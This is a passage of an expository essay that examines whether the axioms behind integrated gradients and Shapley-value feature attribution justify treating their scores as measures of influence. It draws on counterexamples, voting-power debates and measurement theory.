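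### A theorem about costs that never fall

The theorem cited for step (1), from Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004), is that a cost-sharing method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. But Friedman was writing about costs, in a setting where meeting no demand costs nothing, the total cost never falls when someone demands more, and nobody pays a negative share. The theorem also requires the cost function to have continuous slopes.

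Networks need not meet any of these conditions. An image classifier's confidence may fall when a pixel gets brighter, and attribution methods must be able to give negative scores to features that lower the output. Sun and Sundararajan noted in 2011 that attribution allows decreasing functions and negative shares, and wrote only that they "suspect" an analogue of Friedman's theorem holds there. The 2017 paper, with Sundararajan as first author, stated the analogue as a proposition, on the grounds that attribution corresponds mathematically to cost sharing with the baseline fixed at zero.

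Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) refuted the proposition with a counterexample in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*. It uses the function $F = x_1x_2$, the baseline (0, 0), the input (1, 0), and the path that goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then (1, 1), then (1, 0).

- On the first leg, $x_2$ rises while $x_1$ is 0. The output stays at 0, so neither feature scores anything.
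- On the second leg, $x_1$ rises while $x_2$ is 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, so $x_1$ gains 1.
- On the third leg, $x_2$ falls while $x_1$ is 1. The output falls back to 0, so $x_2$ loses 1.

The scores are (1, −1). They add up to 0, which is the correct total, and the method satisfies the other three axioms because every path method does. But no average of monotone paths could produce these scores. A monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) keeps $x_2$ at 0, and the output doesn't change while $x_2$ is 0, so both features would score 0. The counterexample gives $x_2$ a score of −1 even though $x_2$ has the same value in the baseline and the input.

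Paths that double back can give much worse scores. Lundstrom and colleagues consider the same function with input (1, 1) and a path that goes clockwise around the edge of the square $n$ times before taking the diagonal. Each lap adds 1 to the first score and subtracts 1 from the second, giving $(0.5 + n,\ 0.5 - n)$. After a hundred laps the scores are 100.5 and −99.5, and all four axioms still hold.

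One could defend step (1) by counting methods that use non-monotone paths as path methods, since the formal definition in the 2017 paper does not require paths to be monotone. But Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, so it would not support this version of the step. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the four axioms allow any method that is not an average of path methods in this wider sense.

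Two other attribution papers made similar mistakes in 2020 when they borrowed results about cost sharing, and Lundstrom and colleagues give counterexamples to both. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a later post about attribution between the layers of a network, repeats the uncorrected claim. It uses Friedman's theorem to conclude that only averages over monotone paths satisfy the four axioms, without mentioning his restrictions on the functions or the scores.

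### Bent paths that preserve symmetry

Step (2) fails for a simpler reason. The proof shows that the path must keep two interchangeable features equal if their values match in both the baseline and the input. If their values differ in either, the symmetry axiom does not constrain the path, which may curve. Lerma and Lucas made this point with a family of curved paths that become straight whenever the axiom applies.

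Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a tidier example in which every path is monotone. For inputs between 0 and 1, let

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

Two features with the same starting and final values have the same exponent, so they stay equal along the path. Otherwise they move at different rates. For $F = x_1x_2$, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1/2), the exponents are 1 and 1/4, so $x_2$ makes most of its change early. This path gives $x_1$ a score of 0.4 and $x_2$ a score of 0.1, whereas the straight line gives each 0.25.

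A stronger symmetry axiom does not solve the problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried requiring that, if $F$ treats two features alike, swapping their values in both the baseline and the input swaps their scores. A method that uses a bent path can still satisfy this axiom if it uses the mirror-image path when the values are swapped. Their example goes from (1, 0) to (2, 1) through (2, 0), and from (0, 1) to (1, 2) through (0, 2), and uses straight paths for every other pair of baseline and input.

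Lerma and Lucas call their own curves artificial and see no reason to use them in practice. Other researchers have a practical reason to avoid the straight line, since the slopes along it can fluctuate sharply and produce noisy scores. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) reduces this noise by adapting the path to the network, and argues that the path still preserves symmetry when interchangeable features keep equal values along it. The drawback is that two networks may have different paths, so adding their scores need not give the scores for a network that sums their outputs.

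### Repairing the first step

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired step (1) with an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. It says that no feature may receive a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output, whatever values the other features take between their own baseline and actual values. This rules out the scores (1, −1), because only $x_1$ changes there, and changing it while $x_2$ is 0 leaves the output at 0.

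The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds a linear function to an arbitrary smooth function so that Friedman's theorem applies. For example, $F = -x_1x_2$ falls on the unit square as either feature rises, but $F + x_1 + x_2$ never falls. Friedman's theorem applies to this sum and to $x_1 + x_2$ alone, so linearity lets us subtract the second set of scores from the first to get the scores for $F$. The same steps work for any function with continuous slopes on a bounded region, if the linear function is steep enough. Shifting and reflecting the coordinates extends the proof to baselines other than zero.

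The result extends to networks with ReLU and max operations if the method gives them scores and its paths don't run along the kinks.

In 2011 Sun and Sundararajan had already used a slightly stronger condition than the new axiom. Their condition, conditional nonnegativity, applies to each variable separately. If the output never falls as a variable rises, and the variable rises between baseline and input, its score must not be negative. The 2017 proposition left this condition out.

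### Four ways to single out the straight line

The repaired first step still allows the Shapley value and many other averages. In the published version of their paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) prove four theorems that, under their conditions, rule out every method except integrated gradients. The theorems cover analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point, and most also cover ReLU networks wherever the integrated gradients scores exist. Implementation invariance holds automatically because every method they consider uses only the function, the input and the baseline.

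| Distinctive axioms | Other axioms | Methods compared | Functions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, affine scale invariance | none needed | single monotone paths | analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality, affine scale invariance | completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity | all | analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Symmetric monotonicity | completeness, dummy, linearity; for ReLU networks, also non-decreasing positivity | all | analytic functions and ReLU networks |
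| A fixed rule for monomials, continuity | none needed | all | analytic functions |

Affine scale invariance means that a feature's score doesn't change when we change the feature's units or zero point and adjust the model to match. For example, a temperature should get the same score in Fahrenheit as in Celsius. This axiom repairs step (2). Whenever the baseline and input differ in every feature, we can rescale the features so that the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones. The path for this case therefore determines the path for all the others. Since the features start equal and end equal, symmetry requires the path to follow the diagonal, which is still a straight line when we undo the rescaling.

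Proportionality applies to functions that depend only on the sum of their inputs. It requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero. For $F = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (1, 3), the total is 64, so the scores must be 16 and 48. The Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Proportionality makes sense if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are dollars that two investors put into the same fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that at first glance it seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining a model.

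Symmetric monotonicity resembles the strong monotonicity that Young used for the Shapley value. Suppose that, everywhere between baseline and input, the slope for feature $i$ in one model is no greater than the slope for feature $j$ in another. Then the score of $i$ divided by the change in $i$ cannot exceed the score of $j$ divided by the change in $j$. This comparison is natural for two pixels but less natural for an applicant's income in dollars and age in years, because the ranking of the two slopes depends on the units. For ReLU networks, a version of this axiom that allows for kinks can replace non-decreasing positivity.

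The fourth theorem starts from monomials, which are products of powers such as $x_1^{100}x_2$, measured from the baseline. It requires each feature's share to be proportional to its exponent. If both features rise by 2, the output rises by $2^{101}$, and $x_1$ gets 100/101 of it, whereas the Shapley value would give each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that the 100/101 split "appears equitable". A continuity condition then extends the rule to all analytic functions, which are limits of sums of monomials. Integrated gradients already divides monomials this way, so anyone who doubts the method has little reason to accept the axiom. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks. However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also show that if we replace each ReLU with increasingly close smooth approximations, the scores approach those of the original network, as long as the line does not run along a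 kink.

The last three theorems assume no path, and the first assumes only that there is a single monotone one. Sarpong and Commey's objection that every characterisation of integrated gradients fixes the path in advance therefore does not hold, but they are right that all the theorems rely on assumptions.

Another approach is to accept that the path is a choice. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that once a smooth path is fixed, a short list of axioms determines the scores along it. The paper leaves the choice of path to the user or to a generative model.

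### One bicycle, two answers

Suppose a workshop has one bicycle frame and three pairs of wheels. The number of bicycles it can build is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ counts frames and $x_2$ counts pairs of wheels. The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3).

Along the straight line $(t, 3t)$, frames are always the scarcer part. The slope is 1 for frames and 0 for wheels, so integrated gradients gives (1, 0). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the parts can arrive. In either order, the first part adds nothing and the second adds 1, so the average is (1/2, 1/2).

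Sundararajan and colleagues used this function in 2017, without the bicycles, to compare the two methods. They wrote that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other." Their reservations about the Shapley value were that it takes too much computation and that mixing parts of the input with parts of the baseline may produce examples unlike anything in the training data.

Integrated gradients can also change abruptly here. At (1, 1.01) it gives the whole score to $x_1$, and at (1.01, 1) it gives the whole score to $x_2$, although the output is 1 in both cases. At (1, 1) the scores are undefined. Lundstrom and colleagues note that kinks like this one can make the scores of a ReLU network hypersensitive to small changes in the input. The Shapley value is (1/2, 1/2) at all three points.

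The first of the four theorems does not settle the disagreement. The Shapley value satisfies symmetry, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and all four of the original axioms. The theorem excludes it only by restricting methods to a single path, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify by saying that one path takes the least computation. Saving computation is a good reason to run integrated gradients on an image with 10,000 pixels, but it is irrelevant to how much the wheels contributed.

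The other three theorems exclude the Shapley value through proportionality, symmetric monotonicity or the rule for monomials, and those conditions need to be defended. Friedman didn't need an axiom against negative shares, because his definition of a cost share already ruled them out. When the theorem is applied to networks, that restriction has to be assumed separately. The 2017 paper did not state this assumption, and its proof fails without it. The repaired theorems state their assumptions and their proofs are sound, so premise (2) of the argument from uniqueness now holds for integrated gradients. But each added axiom makes premise (1), that any correct measure of contribution satisfies the axioms, harder to defend.

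Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method, and they treat the distinctive axioms as a guide to where integrated gradients is preferable. Even completeness is disputed. One reader of the Apollo Research post argued that attribution does not need it, and the post's author replied that scores without some such bound hardly seem to be attributions. In the workshop, the scores (1, 0) would help a manager decide what to order next, since more wheels would not produce another bicycle. But the zero would badly mislead a manager who wants to know whether the workshop could do without wheels.

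## Whether the axioms describe influence or prescribe a fair division

Suppose three people who live along the same road share a taxi. The fare is 3 to the first home, 7 to the second and 10 to the third. The Shapley value divides the full fare of 10 into 1, 3 and 6. All three passengers travel the first stretch, so each pays a third of its cost. The second and third passengers split the next 4, and the third pays the final 3 alone.

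The axioms are easy to justify here. Completeness means the driver gets the whole fare. Dummy means nobody pays for a stretch they don't travel, and symmetry means people who travel the same stretch pay the same for it. Linearity means the driver can charge for the whole journey or for each stretch separately without changing what anyone pays.

These are reasons for treating people fairly. Premise (1) of the argument from uniqueness is that any correct measure of a feature's contribution satisfies the axioms. It needs a different kind of reason, because pixels and words don't share costs and have no claim to equal treatment. Researchers sometimes move from one kind of reason to the other without comment. *RankSHAP* (2024), a paper on explaining systems that rank search results, notes that the axioms come from game theory, where they are used to distribute costs and rewards fairly. It then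 treats them as necessary for an attribution to be "valid".

### Completeness without a bill

Epidemiologists regularly measure influence without requiring the parts to add up to the whole. For each risk factor, they estimate the fraction of deaths that would not have occurred without it. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* quotes such figures for deaths from oesophageal cancer worldwide: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass index and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%, which is possible because one death can count towards several figures. If a death required both smoking and alcohol, removing either would have prevented it. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* warns that such fractions generally cannot be summed.

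The disease-attribution paper treats the total as a problem and divides the deaths again so that the shares add up to 100%. It assigns 16.3% to smoking alone, separate shares to combinations of factors, and 25.4% to causes outside the list. But a health ministry that wants to know how many deaths eliminating smoking would prevent still needs the 39.1% figure.

Some influences are additive. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, begins with a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Physicists can say how much each contributes, because separate laws give the gravitational and electrical forces, and the two forces add. A model that adds its inputs is similar. But nothing comparable determines how much of the spam filter's 0.6 belongs to "prize". Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see no clear reason to expect importance to be additive, especially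 when features interact.

Philosophers disagree about whether the causes of a single event have degrees. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, argue that they do, partly because people readily think of causes this way. Even if they are right, the degrees need not add up to a fixed total.

One remaining reason to require completeness is that someone who asks why the filter gave 0.9 instead of 0.1 may want an answer that accounts for the whole gap and counts nothing twice. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) suggests reading Shapley scores as answers to this kind of question. It is reasonable to want this from an itemised account, but that doesn't show that every measure of influence must be one.

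### A hard case for linearity

The linearity axiom concerns addition, which people often do with taxi bills but seldom with models. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and dummy. They also show what it achieves in the model $x_1 + 10x_2$, where both features equal 1 and have an average of 0. The Shapley scores are 1 and 10. Without linearity, a rule could give each feature 5.5, which would hide that the second feature contributes ten times as much as the first.

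*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) presents a harder case by using the three numbers from the taxi example to describe how well a model performs with different features. The model scores 3 with the first feature alone, 7 with the second whether or not it has the first, and 10 with the third whatever else it has. Someone choosing features should keep the third and drop the other two, which add nothing to it. But the Shapley values are still 1, 3 and 6, so those two features get 40% of the credit. Linearity lets us split the 10 into 3, 4 and 3 and share out each piece separately. In the taxi example, each piece corresponds to a stretch of road that people travel, but here the pieces are only a way of writing 10 as a sum.

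Fryer and colleagues reproduced the problem with simulated data, in which the outcome was the largest of three variables plus noise. The third variable alone achieved the full performance of 546, but the Shapley values of the three variables were 70, 151 and 325.

Rejecting linearity would not remove the problem, because Young derived the Shapley value without assuming linearity. He used strong monotonicity instead, which is easier to defend as a claim about influence. It says that if a feature adds at least as much to every subset of the other features in one model as in another, its score in the first model should not be lower. But the resulting score still depends on every subset of features. Verdinelli and Wasserman question why anyone should care about the smaller models built from these subsets, since most of them predict badly.

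### A hard case for dummy

Whether a feature the model ignores should score zero depends on what the score is for. Suppose a bank's model uses the applicant's postcode and ignores race, although the data include both. A score of zero for race correctly describes the model's formula, but it would be a poor summary for an auditor looking for discrimination, because the model could still reproduce redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, often those where Black people lived.

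Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute over such cases. Some researchers want a score to include indirect influence through a related feature, while others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Each side can choose a value function that fits its view. If the value function fills in absent features independently of the present ones, race gets a score of zero. If it estimates absent features from the present ones, race can get a nonzero score because it helps to predict the postcode. Race is then no longer a dummy in the game, so the axiom holds either way and cannot settle the dispute.

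Verdinelli and Wasserman describe an extreme version of the second choice, in which ten features always have the same value and an outcome depends on the sum of the last nine. If each feature has a variance of 1, together they explain a variance of 81. The Shapley value gives a tenth of this, 8.1, to every feature, including the first, which the formula does not use. (The formula printed in the paper would give that feature 100, more than the total of 81.) The Shapley value violates an axiom they propose, under which a feature scores zero exactly when the prediction formula does not depend on it.

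### A hard case for symmetry

Passengers can complain if they pay more than others for the same ride, but unequal scores are not unfair to pixels. A defender of symmetry can instead argue that we should not treat two features differently without a reason, though it may be unclear whether there is one.

In one example, the model is $x_1 + x_2$ and each feature is either 1 or 2. The first feature is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%. For the input (2, 2), compared with the average, the Shapley scores are 0.1 and 0.9. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) counts such results as a violation of symmetry, since the formula treats the features alike and their values are equal. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) replies that the unequal scores make sense because the second value is further from its average. It adds that the scores still satisfy symmetry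 in the game, where the two features change the output by different amounts.

Causal knowledge can also be a reason for unequal scores. If a model takes both date of birth and age, an analyst may want to credit date of birth because it determines age. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to do this by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. They object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

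### When the highest scores pick the wrong features

In another of Fryer and colleagues' examples, two features each give a performance of 7 alone, and also 7 together. A third feature gives 0 alone but raises the performance to 10 when combined with either of them. The Shapley values are 4, 4 and 2. Keeping the two features with the highest scores gives a performance of 7, while replacing either with the third would give 10.

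They also simulated an outcome that was the sum of three independent features plus noise. A fourth feature, Z, was the same sum with its own noise, so it added nothing to a model that already included the other three. Yet when they divided up the share of variance that the features explain, Z got 0.26 and the others got 0.16 each. Selecting the three features with the highest scores would keep Z and drop one of the useful ones. A direct calculation shows that this would reduce the explained variance from 75% to 62.5%.

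Mean absolute SHAP scores across the data for a trained model also ranked Z first, by 1.4 to 1.1. But SAGE, which applies the Shapley value to the model's prediction error, gave Z a score of 1 and the others 4 each. The same uniqueness theorem applies to both methods, so it cannot explain why only one ranked the features correctly. SAGE, however, failed in a simulation modelled on the first example.

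Shapley did not design his value for choosing features, as its supporters could point out, so a high score does not mean that a model needs the feature, even though that is one of the most natural meanings of "important". Fryer and colleagues conclude that the relevance of the scores depends on the particular game, and they warn that axioms advertised as "favourable and fair" encourage "magical thinking".

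### Other ways to divide the total

*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) makes the more general objection that the axioms cannot correct a badly chosen value function. A value function for $d$ features produces $2^d$ numbers, an attribution method condenses them into $d$ scores, and the axioms apply only to the condensing. The paper concludes that Shapley's theorem gives little justification for using his rule to explain models. It keeps only the completeness axiom, because that axiom connects the scores to the quantity the researcher wanted to divide.

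Many other rules satisfy completeness. The Weber set contains the rules that average over the orders in which features arrive, with any weighting of those orders. The Harsanyi set contains the rules that divide up the coefficients from the proof of Shapley's theorem. The Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the features in its set, but a Harsanyi rule may split it among them in any proportions. In the bank's loan model, income belongs to every set with a non-zero coefficient, so a rule that assigns every coefficient entirely to income produces the scores 1, 0 and 0.

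Il Idrissi and colleagues use an example to show why someone might want a different rule. Their model is $X_1 + X_2$, and it ignores a third feature, $X_3$. Each feature has a variance of 1, and $X_3$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with $X_1 $ and none with $X_2$. The Shapley value gives $X_3$ a share of $\rho^2/4$ of the output variance, so with a correlation of 0.8 the three shares are 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16. Proportional marginal effects, a rule that uses proportional instead of equal sharing, gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0 whatever the correlation.

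The second set of scores matches the formula better. But someone who saw only the third feature could still predict 32% of the variance, so 0.16 is not absurd as a measure of information. We can prefer zero only if we have already decided that the scores should describe the formula.

Verdinelli and Wasserman reject completeness, the one axiom that Il Idrissi and colleagues consider essential. Completeness is necessary for dividing a quantity into parts, but it has no obvious role in measuring how strongly an outcome depends on a feature.

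### Axioms as definitions

A defender of the axioms can accept all these cases and give up the claim that the axioms describe something already present in a network. The axioms may instead define a quantity, as a formula defines a country's average income. That average need not be anyone's actual income, but it is still useful to people who know how to calculate it.

Much of the case for this view comes from Sarpong and Commey. They point out that a theorem about a method holds for every model and dataset it covers, whereas a result on one benchmark may not hold on another. The axioms also help to explain why methods disagree. For example, integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagreed about the bicycle workshop even though both calculations were correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct is usually "ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which axioms one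 prefers. No experiment could settle such a dispute, but stating the axioms makes it a decision about modelling.

Mathematical definitions can also reveal agreement between methods that is hard to see in the scores. KernelSHAP fits a weighted regression to a model's outputs, which looks nothing like averaging over feature orders, yet it gives exactly the Shapley values if it uses every subset of features. Critics of the axioms also have to make assumptions, since even deleting a word requires deciding what to put in its place.

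Some of the critics also doubt that a true importance exists for a score to match. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) calls the notion "inherently subjective". Verdinelli and Wasserman quote other statisticians who say that variable importance has no ground truth, and they admit that one of their own axioms is debatable.

This defence defines the quantity to be measured as a feature's Shapley share, so premise (3), that there is a definite quantity to measure, is true by definition. Premise (1) is also true, since any correct measure of Shapley shares satisfies Shapley's axioms. But the conclusion is then only that Shapley scores measure Shapley shares.

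Users usually want to conclude that the scores describe each feature's influence, not only that they divide the output fairly. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) quotes an influential 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which claims that the axioms together ensure that the scores reflect any effect a feature might have on the output. Consider a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. With both features present and a baseline of neither, whichever feature arrives first adds 1 and the other subtracts 1. Both Shapley scores are therefore 0, although removing either feature would change the output from 0 to 1. The 2010 claim is false if "effect" means what happens when a feature changes, and true only by definition if it means Shapley share.

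The word "importance" causes the same difficulty. "Reasoning" causes a greater one because the definition doesn't mention the steps a network takes to reach its output. Researchers can define a new term however they like, but if they use a word that already means something else, they need evidence that it fits the quantity.

The question of which method is correct also becomes well-posed once someone says what the scores are for. If they are for choosing features, anyone can check whether the set chosen by SHAP predicts better than the one chosen by SAGE. Sarpong and Commey accept part of this point. They want researchers to report their assumptions with their scores, and they cite Fryer and colleagues' work to argue that a game used to select features must suit that purpose.

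### An agreed formula with a disputed meaning

Political scientists have had a similar dispute about voting power. In 1954 Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied the Shapley value to committees. A voter's score on the resulting Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orderings of the voters in which that voter's support turns a losing group into a winning one. Researchers agree on the formula but disagree about what it measures. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, distinguish a voter's influence over whether proposals pass from a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winners. They think the index measures the expected share, and that researchers have wrongly treated influence as something to divide up like a prize.

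In a committee of three, the Shapley-Shubik index gives each member 1/3 under both majority rule and unanimity. But a member's Banzhaf value, the probability of deciding the outcome when the other two vote at random, is 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Felsenthal and Machover describe a committee of four in which one member has no vote and the other three must all agree to pass a proposal. If the fourth member gains a vote and passing still takes three votes, an original voter's chance of being decisive rises from 1/4 to 3/8, but that voter's Shapley–Shubik score falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

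Shapley and Shubik claimed that any scheme other than their own for assigning power in a committee "leads to logical inconsistency". Felsenthal and Machover call this claim false because Shapley's 1953 proof does not cover voting games. Dubey's transfer axiom closes that gap, but they do not find it compelling for voting power.

In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000), Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Shapley–Shubik index has no plausible support apart from its axioms. In their view, the Banzhaf value doesn't need axioms to support it, because it is the probability of casting a decisive vote. They also explain that these probabilities should not be added up as if they were shares, because two voters can both be decisive in the same vote.

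Others defend the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence. In 1977 Philip Straffin derived it from a different assumption about how people vote, though Felsenthal and Machover object that his voters behave like identical clones. Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz argue that critics have not sufficiently justified treating the index as merely a share of a prize. Both sides would calculate the same index for any committee, but they disagree about what voters want and how they behave, which the axioms do not specify.

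## Representation and uniqueness theorems in measurement theory

Measurement theory also has axioms and uniqueness theorems, but its axioms describe the things people measure. Its most influential branch, the representational theory of measurement, studies when numbers can stand for relations among objects. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, identify two basic problems. The first is existence, or whether we can assign numbers to objects in a way that preserves the relations among them. A representation theorem proves that we can if those relations meet certain conditions. The second is uniqueness, or how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers.

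### From rods to numbers

Suppose we have a box of straight rods and no ruler. We can compare two rods without using numbers by placing them side by side, with one pair of ends level, and seeing which extends further. We write $a \succsim b$ if rod $a$ is at least as long as rod $b$, and $a \sim b$ if they are equally long. We can also combine two rods, again without numbers, by laying them end to end in a straight line. We write $a \circ b$ for the longer rod this makes.

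Luce and Suppes list the conditions that these operations must meet:

- *Order*: we can compare any two rods, and if $a \succsim b$ and $b \succsim c$, then $a \succsim c$.
- *Commutativity and associativity*: $a \circ b \sim b \circ a$, and $(a \circ b) \circ c \sim a \circ (b \circ c)$.
- *Monotonicity*: $a \succsim b$ exactly when $a \circ c \succsim b \circ c$.
- *Positivity*: two copies of a rod laid end to end are longer than one.
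- *The Archimedean condition*: enough copies of any rod, laid end to end, reach at least as far as any other rod.
- *Solvability*: if $a$ is longer than $b$, some rod $c$ is so short that $a$ is still longer than $b \circ c$.

If all of these hold, there is a function $f$ from rods to positive numbers such that

$$f(a) \geq f(b) \text{ exactly when } a \succsim b, \qquad f(a \circ b) = f(a) + f(b)$$

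We can find the numbers by counting. We choose a rod $u$ as the unit and make copies of it and of $b$. If a row of ten copies of $b$ is at least as long as a row of 23 copies of $u$ but shorter than a row of 24, then $f(b)$ is at least 2.3 and less than 2.4 units. Longer rows narrow the range further.

The same counting proves uniqueness. Suppose another function $g$ also preserves both relations. The comparison of ten copies with 23 and 24 puts $g(b)/g(u)$ in the same range as $f(b)/f(u)$. Longer rows make this range as narrow as we like, so the two ratios are equal. So $g(b) = c\,f(b)$, where $c = g(u)/f(u)$ is the same for every rod. Replacing $f$ with $g$ only changes the unit, like converting inches to centimetres.

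A theorem like this could support premise (3) of the argument from uniqueness, that there is a definite quantity to measure. If the rods meet the conditions, then "$b$ is 2.3 times as long as $u$" summarises a set of comparisons that anyone can repeat.

### How the attribution theorems differ

The conditions on rods can turn out to be false. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, points out that we can test commutativity directly by laying two rods end to end in one order and then in the other. Some attributes fail such tests or don't permit them. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, notes that geologists can rank minerals by hardness but have no procedure for combining the hardness of two minerals, so adding the ranks would be meaningless. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*,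 describes experiments in which people heard two sounds and produced a third sound of average loudness. Their answers depended consistently on which sound came first, so commutativity is false for this kind of averaging.

No network could fail the Shapley axioms in this way, because the axioms constrain the attribution method. If a model uses every feature, for example, the dummy axiom does not apply. The Shapley formula produces scores for every possible game, so we learn nothing about a network from the fact that it has Shapley scores. The theorems for integrated gradients do place conditions on the function, but these mainly ensure that its gradients exist along the path.

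The two kinds of uniqueness also differ. The theorem about rods shows that any two assignments of numbers that preserve the relations differ only in their unit. It doesn't determine whether to measure with a ruler, a tape measure or a timed pulse of light. The theorems about attribution each single out one method, and the methods they exclude differ from it by more than a unit. In the bank's loan model, income scores four times as much as savings on the Shapley value and three times as much on the Banzhaf value, and changing the unit can't change either ratio.

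Measurement theorists also make conventional choices. We could replace every length $f(a)$ with $e^{f(a)}$, and laying rods end to end would then correspond to multiplying numbers instead of adding them. The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen addition. But we can recover the ordinary lengths by taking the logarithm, whereas we can't calculate a model's Banzhaf scores from its Shapley scores alone.

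The third difference is what the numbers let us predict. If $f(b) = 2f(a)$, two copies of $a$ will match $b$. The spam filter's scores of 0.5 for "free" and 0.3 for "prize" don't predict what either word does alone, since "free" by itself adds only 0.2 and "prize" adds nothing. The scores do add up to the effect of the two words together, but only because completeness requires it.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, complains that AI evaluation rarely engages with modern measurement theory, and proposes the representational theory as one of its foundations. The first difficulty in applying this theory to attribution is that features have no equivalent of laying two rods end to end, the operation used to measure length.

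### Measuring two factors through one result

Psychologists had the same difficulty. In the first half of the twentieth century, the physicist Norman Campbell argued that they could not measure sensations because they had no way to combine them as we combine lengths by laying rods end to end. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that measurement does not require such an operation. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, applies when two factors jointly affect something that we can rank. For example, the size of a reward and the delay before receiving it affect how much someone wants it.

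Let $(a, x)$ be a combination of level $a$ of the first factor and level $x$ of the second. Besides an ordering of the combinations, the theory has two main conditions:

- *Independence*: if $(a,x)$ ranks at least as high as $(b,x)$ for one level $x$, it does so for every level of the second factor. The same holds with the factors exchanged.
- *The Thomsen condition*: if $(a,z) \sim (c,y)$ and $(c,x) \sim (b,z)$, then $(a,x) \sim (b,y)$.

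Suppose a lender's model gives these credit scores:

| | No savings | Some savings | Large savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Middle income | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| High income | 30 | 40 | 60 |

Independence holds, since every row rises from left to right and every column rises from top to bottom. The two scores of 20 mean that acquiring some savings is worth as much as moving from a low to a middle income. The two outer scores of 40 mean that going from some savings to large savings is worth as much as going from a middle to a high income. If the two factors add, then going from no savings to large savings must be worth as much as going from a low to a high income. An applicant with a low income and large savings should therefore score the same as one with a high income and no savings, but they score 35 and 30. The Thomsen condition fails, so no assignment of points to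 incomes and savings can reproduce the ranking by addition.

If both conditions hold, together with versions of the Archimedean and solvability conditions, there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ for which the sum $f_1(a) + f_2(x)$ ranks the combinations correctly. These functions are unique except that we can choose a common unit for both and a separate zero point for each. According to Luce and Suppes, the theory extends to any finite number of factors. With three or more factors, the Thomsen condition follows from a suitably strengthened version of independence.

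### A foundation for additive models

The following application of conjoint measurement to attribution is our own, not a published result. The objects are inputs to a model, and we rank them by the model's output. Anyone who can run the model can observe this ranking.

Suppose that the model is a sum of one-feature functions,

$$F(x_1, x_2) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$$

where both functions are continuous over a range of values and neither is constant. Independence holds because, when two inputs have the same value of $x_2$, the term $g_2(x_2)$ cancels from the comparison. The Thomsen condition holds because we can add the two equations in it and cancel the terms that appear on both sides. Continuity takes care of the other two conditions.

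The ranking therefore has an additive representation. The functions $g_1$ and $g_2$ are one such pair, so by the uniqueness theorem any other pair has the form $f_i = r g_i + s_i$, where $r$ is positive and the same for both features. To get a score for feature $i$, compare its value with its baseline value:

$$f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i) = r\,[g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)]$$

The zero points $s_i$ have disappeared, and requiring the scores to add up to the change in output sets $r$ to 1.

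The attribution axioms give the same scores. $F$ is the sum of two models that depend on one feature each. In the first model, the dummy axiom gives the second feature a score of zero, so completeness gives the first feature the entire change, $g_1(x_1) - g_1(x'_1)$. The same argument applies to the second model, and linearity lets us add the two models' scores to get the scores for $F$.

With these scores, unlike the spam filter's, returning any group of features to their baseline values changes the output by exactly the total of their scores. But the Shapley theorem adds little here, because for a sum of one-feature functions, the Banzhaf value, integrated gradients and deleting one feature at a time all give the same numbers as the Shapley value. We also didn't need the symmetry axiom.

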